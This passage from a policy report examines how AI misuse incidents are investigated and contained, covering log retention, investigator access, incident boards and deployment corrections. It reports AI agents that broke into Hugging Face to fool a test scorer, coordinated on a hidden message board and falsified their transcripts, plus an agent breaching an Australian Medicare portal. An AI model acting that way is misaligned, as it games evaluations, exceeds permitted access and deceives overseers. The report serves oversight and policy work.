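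If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, its contracts allow it to keep the text for up to two years, even for a zero-retention customer, so investigators may still have the text to examine. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's different system, Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across related conversations, which stay on the customer's servers or in storage that only the customer can unlock. If the checks find a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity but cannot read the conversations unless the customer chooses to share them.

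A hospital whose employee was misusing the model would probably share its records, but a reseller that was helping people evade the rules would not. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate "severe risk activity", but it promises to give written notice first. That notice would give a guilty customer time to leave, and OpenAI would still have none of the earlier conversations.

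Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models (which it calls Covered Models). It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. OpenAI previewed an alternative on 19 August. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called the move a "competitive wedge" against Anthropic. Within two weeks, Anthropic was backing away from the requirement after business customers complained, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

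That headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default, including for models designated in November. Eligible customers can get zero retention for their own internal applications until Anthropic introduces a system that lets them store the monitoring data themselves. Still, the episode shows why a voluntary retention rule may not last. A company that keeps records for investigators can lose customers to one that doesn't, and only a law can require both to keep them.

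A cloud company may also hold the text. Amazon and Google both sell access to Claude, and Anthropic says that the data it requires them to retain stays in their systems. In June, however, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, listed Claude Fable 5 as available only to customers who agreed to share data with the model's provider. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee told a customer that, for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft kept prompts for up to 30 days and OpenAI could not see them (Singh, 2025). Investigators who send their request to the wrong company could lose several days of logs while they find the right one. Each developer should give the authorities a current list of which companies hold which data.

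An open-weight model running on the user's own computer may leave no log. A website that hosts the weights may have records of who downloaded them, but a popular model has too many downloaders for these records to identify a suspect. Investigators would have to find the person some other way and then search the computer.

### What the law requires companies to keep

Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), the police or another American governmental entity can require a provider to keep its existing records for 90 days, without a judge's approval, while the government seeks a warrant or other legal process. A second request extends this by another 90 days. The provision is part of the Stored Communications Act, so it is similarly unclear whether it covers chatbots, but a developer could preserve the records voluntarily.

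A preservation request cannot recover records the developer has already deleted, and it doesn't require the developer to save future conversations. In the hypothetical case, the police would learn of the leak only from the developer, so the developer has to preserve the records before anyone asks.

European rules add little in this case. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years. A leak that has hurt nobody is not a serious incident under the Code. The requirement also applies to the company's documentation of an incident, which it could keep even after deleting the conversations involved. China requires providers of synthetic-media services to preserve records of illegal content and report it.

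Privacy law, however, limits what developers can keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A company may keep data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American preservation statute would not by itself justify keeping a French user's chats. The developer would have to argue that it had a legitimate interest in preventing serious harm, which could justify keeping a conversation about weapons but probably not every user's conversations.

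The EU's highest court has made a similar distinction for telephone and internet records. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it again rejected indiscriminate retention but accepted that governments could require targeted retention to fight serious crime. Those cases concerned records of who contacted whom and when. Chat logs contain what people wrote, so a law that made developers keep all of them would be even harder to defend.

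### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

On 13 May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright, and they feared that users' deletions were destroying evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order covered individual ChatGPT users and many businesses, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or zero-retention customers.

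OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days. Someone who deleted a chat about an illness on 14 May would normally have expected it to disappear by mid-June, but OpenAI still had it in the autumn. This affected a very large number of people, almost none of whom had any connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI stored the logs separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. As far as the public record shows, no chats were exposed, though users lost the ability to delete them.

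The preservation order's benefit to the lawsuit is less clear. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. These conversations predated the preservation order, though the order may have saved some that users would have deleted in the meantime.

A weapons investigation is a stronger reason to intrude on users' privacy than a copyright suit is. But it requires far fewer conversations, and keeping the chats of hundreds of millions of people to find one user's would intrude on everyone else's privacy as much as keeping them for a copyright suit would.

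### A duty to keep flagged conversations

A better law would require developers to preserve records only when their own systems or staff flag a conversation as possible help with a CBRN weapon. The developer would preserve the flagged conversation, the account's other conversations from the previous 30 days and the account data. It would hold these records in sealed storage for 90 days, extend that to a year if a specialist saw reason for concern, and delete them early if the specialist found none. The duty would override zero-retention contracts.

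The rules on reporting child sexual abuse material are a close precedent. Since 2024, a provider that reports such material to NCMEC has had to preserve the reported contents for a year and limit which employees can see them. OpenAI already keeps suspected abuse images from zero-retention customers because the law requires it to report those images. Businesses have accepted that exception, so another narrow one should not make zero retention worthless to them.

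The duty would still affect many innocent people. For the hypothetical chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, the filter wrongly flagged about 120,000 people each week. If they were different people every week, a 90-day hold would cover private conversations from about 1.5 million users at a time, or roughly one in 800. That is still far fewer conversations than the 2025 order covered.

This design would fail in the invented case if "flagged" meant "blocked", because the classifier blocked none of the messages and the developer would not have to keep anything extra. The threshold for keeping a conversation therefore has to be lower than the threshold for blocking an answer. Suppose the user sends 50 weapons-relevant messages from one account in the first 30 days, and each has a 5% chance of crossing the lower threshold. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Because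 the duty reaches back 30 days, a single flag in that period would save the account's conversations from the start. With the same numbers for the other two accounts, the chance of saving all three would be about 79%.

Those figures are optimistic, because a classifier that misses one message will probably miss similar ones. If lowering the threshold produced ten times as many false flags, the developer would be holding the conversations of about 15 million innocent users at a time.

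A lower threshold would not help with subjects the classifier was never designed to detect, such as the novel toxins in two of Anthropic's cases. Developers should therefore also flag advanced biology when the account shows warning signs, such as logins through a known reseller's proxies. Neither the biology nor the account signs would justify keeping many records on their own.

Legislators could instead require developers to keep everything for 60 days, which would preserve all the conversations in the invented case. But this would double the retention period for customers who have already objected to 30 days. Faster review would save much of the same evidence with less intrusion on privacy. With 30-day logs and no flags, the developer loses nine days of conversations because of the nine-day delay. If the reviewer had connected the accounts on the day of the last session, only the first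 five days would have been missing. If a weekly review had connected them during the first month, the developer would have lost nothing.

On day 44, the developer should freeze all three accounts before it finishes its report or decides whether to name the user. If it kept logs for only 30 days and waited for a police request that arrived a week later, it would lose another week of text, leaving investigators with only the last two weeks of a five-week project.

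## Giving investigators access to the company

Frozen records help an investigation only if someone outside the company can examine them. In the invented case, the developer could tell the authorities what its model disclosed and which safeguard failed, but it would be reporting on its own mistake. How thoroughly an outside investigator could check that account would depend on what the company showed them.

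### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | Question it answers in the invented case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Had the developer foreseen this kind of misuse, and what had it promised to do about it? | They describe what the company planned, which may differ from what it did |
| Staff interviews | Why did nobody connect the three accounts sooner? | Staff may forget, or may fear for their jobs |
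| Logs | What did the user learn, and did anyone else learn it? | They expose users' private conversations |
| Queries to the model | Would the same questions still get dangerous answers? | The model words its answers differently each time |
| The model without its safeguards | How much help could a user get if every filter failed? | The tests may produce new dangerous material |
| Weights | Does the model still hold knowledge that the developer believed it had removed? | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |

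Ortega's proposal covers most of this list. Once the immediate threat is over, Ortega would give a government agency "intelligence-gathering" authority to find the root cause. The agency could read the developer's documents, including the national security case. It would also get extensive black-box access (sending the model questions and reading its answers) and some white-box access to the model's internal workings. The documents would show whether the developer had overlooked the danger or had prepared for it and failed. The developer would need a better list of threats if it had never considered novel toxins, or a better classifier if its classifier had missed a listed toxin.

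Interviews matter because logs record what people did but rarely why they did it. In the invented case, the log would show that a reviewer connected the accounts on day 44, but not whether a colleague had suggested checking them a week earlier and a manager had put other work first. The instructions for nuclear accident investigators, which Ortega cites as a model, call for one-to-one interviews with key staff as well as a review of the plant's operating logs.

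Investigators could answer most questions about a leak from documents, interviews and logs. They would also need to query the model to confirm that the developer had repaired the safeguard. Testing a model without safeguards is riskier, and biologists with security clearance should do it on isolated computers. Investigators would seldom need a copy of the weights. Ortega acknowledges that researchers' tools cannot reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer, so he expects white-box access mainly to speed up black-box testing. The developer could also provide white-box access on its own machines.

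### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented outside investigation of an AI company examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself. The attack was not a case of misuse by a user, and OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report it. But the investigators needed the same kinds of access they would need after a leak, and they published the terms of that access.

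*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

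| Kind of access | What OpenAI allowed | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | Any assessment of OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs |
| Logs | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to the systems that held the data; events after 13 July |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters off, to analyse the transcripts | The unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents involved |
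| Publication | A public report with the investigators' own conclusions | Anything non-public that OpenAI chose to remove |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a message board in a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. A company that wrongly believed its agents were after the answers might guard the answers better and keep setting impossible tasks.

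The inquiry improved as OpenAI released more data. On the first visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in a project, was the name of an agent. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, they would have published a less accurate account.

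They also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An investigator of a leak could similarly take sessions from a billing record and check whether the developer had handed over the conversation for each one.

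In at least 96 of the transcripts examined, or about 7%, an agent had falsified the record so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. Someone misusing an agent might tell it to hide its work in the same way, so investigators should compare the agent's transcript with the records of other systems it accessed.

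The amount of text was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model had run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made errors that the investigators were slow to notice, and it described one plainly malicious act too charitably. They could not rule out that it had lied. A government investigator should at least repeat the analysis with another company's model. In the invented case, a few specialists could read all five weeks of conversations themselves.

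OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and agreed to only seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how far the agents had penetrated OpenAI's own systems. An investigator of a leak could not accept such terms, because they would mainly need to know why the safeguards failed.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also removed some information about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, which is reassuring, although readers cannot verify it themselves.

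They also admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is admirable, but it also points to the main weakness of voluntary access, which is that investigators who need to be invited back have a reason to go easy on the company, even if they try hard not to.

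A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has, required by law once an incident reaches a set severity. METR itself asked for less. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called on companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings.

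Voluntary access had the advantage of speed. The investigators arrived 16 days after the attack ended, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. A subpoena that the company fought in court could have taken months. A law should therefore allow early cooperation and give investigators legal powers to use when cooperation stops.

### The late notice to Australia

Voluntary access also lets the company decide when an investigation begins. In another case that did not involve user misuse, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026 (Australian time). It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

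Government emails and texts released in November provide an unusually exact timeline. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. By then, Australia had been unaware of the breach for 83 days, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of those days.

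OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. Australia's own delays therefore added nine days. OpenAI could have avoided some of that delay by contacting a national cyber security office directly.

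Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thought it better "to inform even with partial information". He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and says it would support mandatory reporting.

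Once it had the notice, Services Australia could check OpenAI's account against its own server logs. After a CBRN leak, investigators have no independent records to check the developer's account against, because no victim's computer is involved.

The documents also show why a government department may not be an ideal investigator. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without "mutual agreement". The department had reason to want this, since attackers could have used the details before it fixed the portal. But it had also run the vulnerable portal, so both it and OpenAI had something to lose from a frank public account.

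### What governments can demand

An investigator with legal powers does not have to accept the company's terms. H.R. 9477, a U.S. House bill on incident reporting, would let the Secretary of Commerce demand records, take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. The Secretary could also investigate outside the United States where the law allows. If a developer refused, the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply.

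The Secretary could use these powers only to enforce the reporting law. In the invented case, an investigator could ask when the reviewer connected the accounts, since the seven-day deadline runs from that discovery. But a developer that had reported on time could object to questions about how it designed its classifier. The Secretary could require future reports to explain causes, but those explanations would come from the company. The bill also covers "books, records, reports, audit materials, and other information" but doesn't mention access to a model. Congress could fix both problems by letting the Secretary use the powers to investigate the causes of any reported incident and by adding model access to the bill's list.

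Arnold and Llerena argue for broad investigative powers on the practical ground that, after a serious incident, officials often discover they need information that nobody thought to include on a reporting form. They also point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most receive the most scrutiny. Compulsory access would at least subject secretive companies to the same questions.

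The European Union already has stronger powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model for this purpose through the programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Both powers have applied since August 2026, and the Commission sent its first information requests that month.

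If the developer in the invented case sold its model in the EU, the Commission could test whether the same method still worked, even though the leak had hurt nobody. However, neither article lets the Commission interview staff or enter an office. It could ask the developer in writing why the accounts went unconnected for so long, but lawyers would probably edit the answer.

During a serious cyber incident, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets the government direct the company responsible for a critical asset to hand over information or take a specified step, if a minister authorises it. As a last resort, the government can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to intervene in the company's systems. The Act covers assets in sectors such as energy, health care and data storage. Its powers therefore apply mainly to whoever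 runs the threatened system, and would not clearly cover an AI developer whose model gave someone weapons advice.

These powers don't help if the evidence no longer exists. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to preserve forensic records for investigators, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

### Making a company build something

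An investigator may need the company's engineers as well as its records. It is unclear how much technical help US authorities can compel a company to give, largely because the most famous dispute over this ended without a ruling.

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used, but it couldn't keep guessing the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. Apple had already given the FBI data from its own servers, but it refused to write the software. It estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and warned that the software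 could be used to unlock other phones. It also argued that Congress had never authorised such an order, and that making it write code was compelled speech.

The FBI withdrew its demand 41 days after the order because someone else had helped it open the phone. In Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had refused to make Apple unlock a drug dealer's iPhone. Neither decision binds other courts. The main precedent is still *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court made a telephone company help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much of a burden helping would place on it, and whether the FBI could manage without the company's help.

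By these tests, an AI developer would have a weaker case than Apple for refusing some requests. The developer is closely connected to a leak because its model supplied the help. Investigators could also hardly manage without the developer, since no outside firm can run a model that exists only on the developer's servers. Putting the user's questions to a saved version of the model would take little work. The developer might already have a version without safeguards, too. OpenAI had one of GPT-5.6 Sol and let the Hugging Face investigators use it.

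Training a new classifier and running it over every customer's logs would be a much larger demand. It would require new software, as in Apple's case, and would also make the company search millions of people's conversations for the government. Apple's argument that Congress had not authorised such demands would apply to all these requests. A statute listing the help a developer must give would avoid a court fight during a weapons investigation. It could require developers to run saved models and explain how a safeguard worked, but not to write new surveillance tools.

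### Who should investigate

The NTSB, an independent agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not punish anyone. It can enter accident sites, inspect records and issue subpoenas, but it also relies on the companies it investigates. An aircraft manufacturer's engineers can take part in an inquiry because they understand the aircraft. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part, and the NTSB alone determines the probable cause. This arrangement would suit AI well because a developer's engineers may be the only people who understand how its filters work together, and they could explain this to investigators without controlling the final report.

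The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to turn them into rules. Ortega would instead let his agency order improvements at all relevant developers. Binding orders would get flaws fixed faster, but an agency that approves a safeguard may be reluctant to blame it for the next incident. This is a good reason to keep the investigator separate from the regulator.

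In 2022, the United States set up a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, under an executive order. Its members were officials and industry specialists. It couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated with its investigation of a Chinese intrusion into the company's email service. The board's damning 2024 report concluded that the intrusion was preventable. An administration can end a board that rests on an executive order, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

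Two bills would create a successor by statute. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in September on a proposal by Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. His board would have subpoena power and would publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, critics object that AI companies largely investigate their own breaches.

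In November, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes the board the bill would create inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect computer networks.

| Body | Legal basis and position | Power to compel evidence | Effect of its findings |
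|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Statute; independent agency | Subpoenas, inspection and entry | Recommendations that regulators may reject |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025 | Executive order; inside Homeland Security | None | Recommendations |
| Markey's proposed board | Statute; independent | Subpoenas | Public recommendations |
| ROOT CAUSE Act's proposed board | Statute; inside CISA | The bill would set rules on access to information | Recommendations; no finding of liability |
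| Ortega's proposed agency | Statute; inside government | Documents and access to the model | Binding orders to developers |

Markey's design is better protected from political pressure, though a president who disliked the board could leave its seats empty. The ROOT CAUSE Act would also require a majority vote before the board opened an investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. A vote helps a small board choose among many cyber incidents. For a CBRN leak, an automatic investigation would be safer once specialists confirmed that the AI's help was serious, because a majority could otherwise vote not to investigate a company with powerful friends.

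A more basic problem is that both boards would investigate cyber incidents. Markey's would examine major incidents and near misses involving federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. The user in the invented case did not break into any computer system, so neither board would clearly have authority to investigate. Each bill would need to explicitly include CBRN leaks among the incidents its board can investigate, and the board would need to hire biologists and chemists as well as computer security specialists. Like the two reporting bills, both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

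Congress can also investigate. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported in December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies over the agents' hacks. Committees can subpoena executives and embarrass them in public. This helps show who knew what and when, but televised hearings are poorly suited to technical questions, such as how a classifier missed five weeks of virology.

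### Trade secrets and classified findings

A developer that opens its systems to investigators may reveal training methods that its rivals want and details of its filters that would help people get past them. H.R. 9477 would exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests and preserve the developer's trade-secret rights. These protections would still apply if the Secretary passed a report to the police or an intelligence agency. The EU's AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code. Investigators can lower the risk further by reading sensitive material on the developer's premises and taking away only their notes.

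Someone also has to decide what counts as a secret. OpenAI decided this for the Hugging Face report. US law, by contrast, lets the NTSB publish a trade secret to protect public health and safety, normally after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment. An AI investigator could work the same way, so that a company could argue for a redaction but not impose one.

When a model has leaked CBRN information, some of the investigator's findings should not be published, because a full account would also show what the user still lacked. The investigator could write a classified report for the government and a public version that explains how the safeguard failed without describing the biology. Other developers would need an intermediate version that explains how the user got past the filters, so that they can check their own models, but omits the answers the user received.

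Security clearance complicates this arrangement. Outside researchers like those who examined the Hugging Face attack may lack clearance, and so may the engineers who have to repair the model. If the government classified too much of its account of the failure, the people responsible for the safeguard might not be allowed to read it.

### Criminal and safety inquiries

After a leak, the police want to find the user and learn what they intended. A safety investigator wants to know why the developer's safeguards failed. Both need the logs, but the police may want to keep the inquiry quiet for months, while the safety investigator wants to warn other developers at once.

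They also need different things from the developer's staff. An engineer is more likely to admit to ignoring a warning if the admission cannot lead to prosecution. The risk of prosecution is greatest after incidents like the Hugging Face attack. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and legal experts debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, against companies whose agents break into other systems. The Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. In the US, employees can invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, although their company cannot, and a good lawyer would advise them to do so.

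Under American transport law, the FBI takes over the lead from the NTSB if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that an accident may have been an intentional crime. This works for a bombed aircraft, where the crime largely explains the crash. The same rule would put the FBI in charge of almost every serious case of AI misuse, because someone may have meant harm, and the failed safeguard could get little attention.

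It would be better for the FBI to investigate the user and a safety board to investigate the developer. Both would get identical copies of the logs on the first day. The board would tell the FBI about any sign of continuing danger but would not share its interviews with the developer's staff, so that engineers could speak freely. If the FBI suspected that someone at the company had knowingly helped the user, it would have to interview that person itself.

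In the hypothetical case, the FBI might ask the board to wait while agents located the user abroad. The board could agree to delay its public report, but it should not delay telling other developers how the user had spread the work across three accounts, because the user might already be trying the same thing with another company's model.

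## Containing an incident, from closing accounts to shutting down a model

An investigation can take months, but the developer has to decide on the first day what to switch off. In the invented case, other people may find the same gap in the filters while engineers are still looking for it. Even after closing the gap, the developer can do nothing about the answers the user has already saved.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out the steps a developer can take once a released model proves dangerous. They adapted the approach from cybersecurity, where a company prepares for an incident, monitors its systems, responds and then restores service. They wanted developers to have many small measures as well as a full shutdown, because a company whose customers depend on a model will hesitate to withdraw it. A bill before the US Congress uses their term, "deployment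 corrections".

### Seven measures

The speeds below are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared in advance.

| Measure | Speed | What it stops | Cost to other users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the accounts | Minutes | Further help through those accounts | Almost none, unless several people share an account | The user opens new accounts or finds a reseller |
| Block a topic or technique | Hours for a crude filter, weeks for a good one | The same help to anyone else | Researchers lose legitimate answers | Users rephrase their questions |
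| Warn other developers | Hours to days | A move to another company's model | None directly, though a warning can name an innocent person | The other company ignores it |
| Restrict a feature to verified users | Days to weeks | Anonymous access to the riskiest help | Scientists without a recognised institution may lose access | Verified users share their accounts, or attackers steal them |
| Throttle use | Minutes | Automated misuse on a large scale | Slower service | The project needs only a few messages |
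| Return to an earlier model | Hours | Help that only the newer model can give | Worse answers and broken applications | The earlier model has the same weakness |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | All use of it on the developer's servers | Everyone loses the service | Users switch to another model |

Closing accounts takes little effort, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker and the operator of the chikungunya platform both came back after a ban. Closing an account also alerts the user. O'Brien and colleagues mention that cybersecurity teams sometimes leave an attacker undisturbed to learn who they are and what they want. A developer could do this after a CBRN leak only if the model gave no further dangerous help in the meantime. In the invented case, the user has been inactive for nine days. The developer could leave the three accounts open for a short time, block all biology requests on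 them and alert staff if anyone logs in. The police would then learn if the user returned, and the user would see what looked like an ordinary refusal.

Blocking a topic protects against misuse by other users, but it can affect many people. If one in 10,000 of the hypothetical chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users asked about the relevant branch of virology, the ban would turn away 120,000 people a week. Blocking the technique is more precise. The classifier in the hypothetical case missed the leak because it scored each message separately, so the fix is to score a user's linked accounts together. Developers can also retrain the model to stop giving the answers. O'Brien and colleagues note that one common form of this training steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying capability, so a new trick might still elicit them.

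A warning to other developers should describe how the user got past the filters and leave out the biology. Naming the user is harder to justify, although US law may be less of an obstacle than one would expect. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it restricts giving a customer's account details, such as an email address, to the government but not to another company. The developer would still need an exception under the Act to share the contents of the conversations, and European privacy law might protect both the contents and the account details.

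Anthropic favours verified access for advanced biology. This would have stopped the hypothetical user from opening three accounts under false details, but it depends on each verified customer keeping others out of their account. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company considers leaving its model available to approved customers during an emergency, but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

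Throttling is useful against misuse that depends on a high volume of prompts. In another of their scenarios, a hostile group uses many AI agents to destabilise a small country, and the developer responds by capping prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services. A cap might also have slowed the AI agents that extracted corporate customers' login data in one of Anthropic's cyber cases. It would do little to stop a weapons project, because a user who sends 50 relevant messages in 30 days averages fewer than two a day, and no developer could set a limit that low for everyone.

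Returning to an earlier model helps if the older one is too weak to do the damage. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, had confined the influenza researcher to its weakest models. But an older model may also have older filters. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also withdrawing previous versions when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem.

Companies have withdrawn models quickly before. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more customers built products on them. Their list of shutdown measures includes destroying a model and its data. Doing this after a leak would destroy evidence, so the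 developer should instead take the model offline and keep a sealed copy.

### Deciding how far to go

In an example from *Deployment Corrections*, the threshold for biological weapons is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used similar capabilities to design a harmless organism. The developer then calls an emergency meeting. Safety-critical customers keep the current model, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until engineers fix the problem.

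That response would be too broad for some leaks. How far the developer goes to contain a leak should depend mainly on how easily others could get the same help. If the invented user succeeded through five weeks of skilled questioning across three accounts, few people could copy the method quickly, and a narrow repair might be enough. If the user had found a short prompt that defeated every filter and posted it online, the developer should withdraw the model until it had a fix, even if the first person to use the prompt had learned little. O'Brien and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a scenario where users share their successes on social media faster than the company can patch its filters.

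On day 44, the developer doesn't yet know which kind of leak it has. It should begin by blocking questions about the relevant biology broadly, then narrow the block as engineers learn more. A few days of refused questions would be tolerable for researchers, but only if the developer lifts the block afterwards.

Someone also needs the authority to act at night or over a weekend. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) stresses that these measures require preset thresholds and continuous logging and monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues describe the cord that any worker on Toyota's production lines could pull to pause work. They also describe vaccine trials that manufacturers paused when a participant fell ill. An independent board investigated, and regulators reviewed its recommendation before a trial resumed. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting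 any on-call reviewer impose a temporary block and requiring people outside the product team to approve its removal. The reviewer would sometimes be wrong, but a mistaken block would last only hours, while waiting could allow a second leak that cannot be reversed.

### What remains after the answers have left

Nobody can take back a procedure once a user has it, but the user still needs materials, equipment and practice to carry it out. These needs give the authorities three ways to limit the harm.

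They can make the materials harder to get, for example by alerting companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. They can watch for signs that someone is attempting the work, such as unusual purchases or related questions to another company's model. They can also prepare in case prevention fails by checking that hospitals could recognise the illness and that suitable drugs or vaccines exist.

The developer's logs can make the official response more precise, because they show which agent the user asked about, what the user already had and where the work got stuck. If officials know that the user lacked one unusual item, they can watch for that item instead of everything the user might need. The developer should therefore have a duty to explain the logs promptly to the right specialists.

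These measures are much weaker than a block on a server. Many materials have ordinary uses, and a new toxin may have no treatment. Warning more suppliers lets officials watch more places, but it also reveals something about the plan to more people. It is also unclear when such an incident ends. O'Brien and colleagues' process finishes when the developer has repaired the model and restored service, but the user could keep the model's answers for years.

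### Open-weight models

Only those three options remain when an open-weight model runs on a private computer. *Deployment Corrections* excludes such models because the restrictions it recommends are largely unenforceable once anyone can download the weights.

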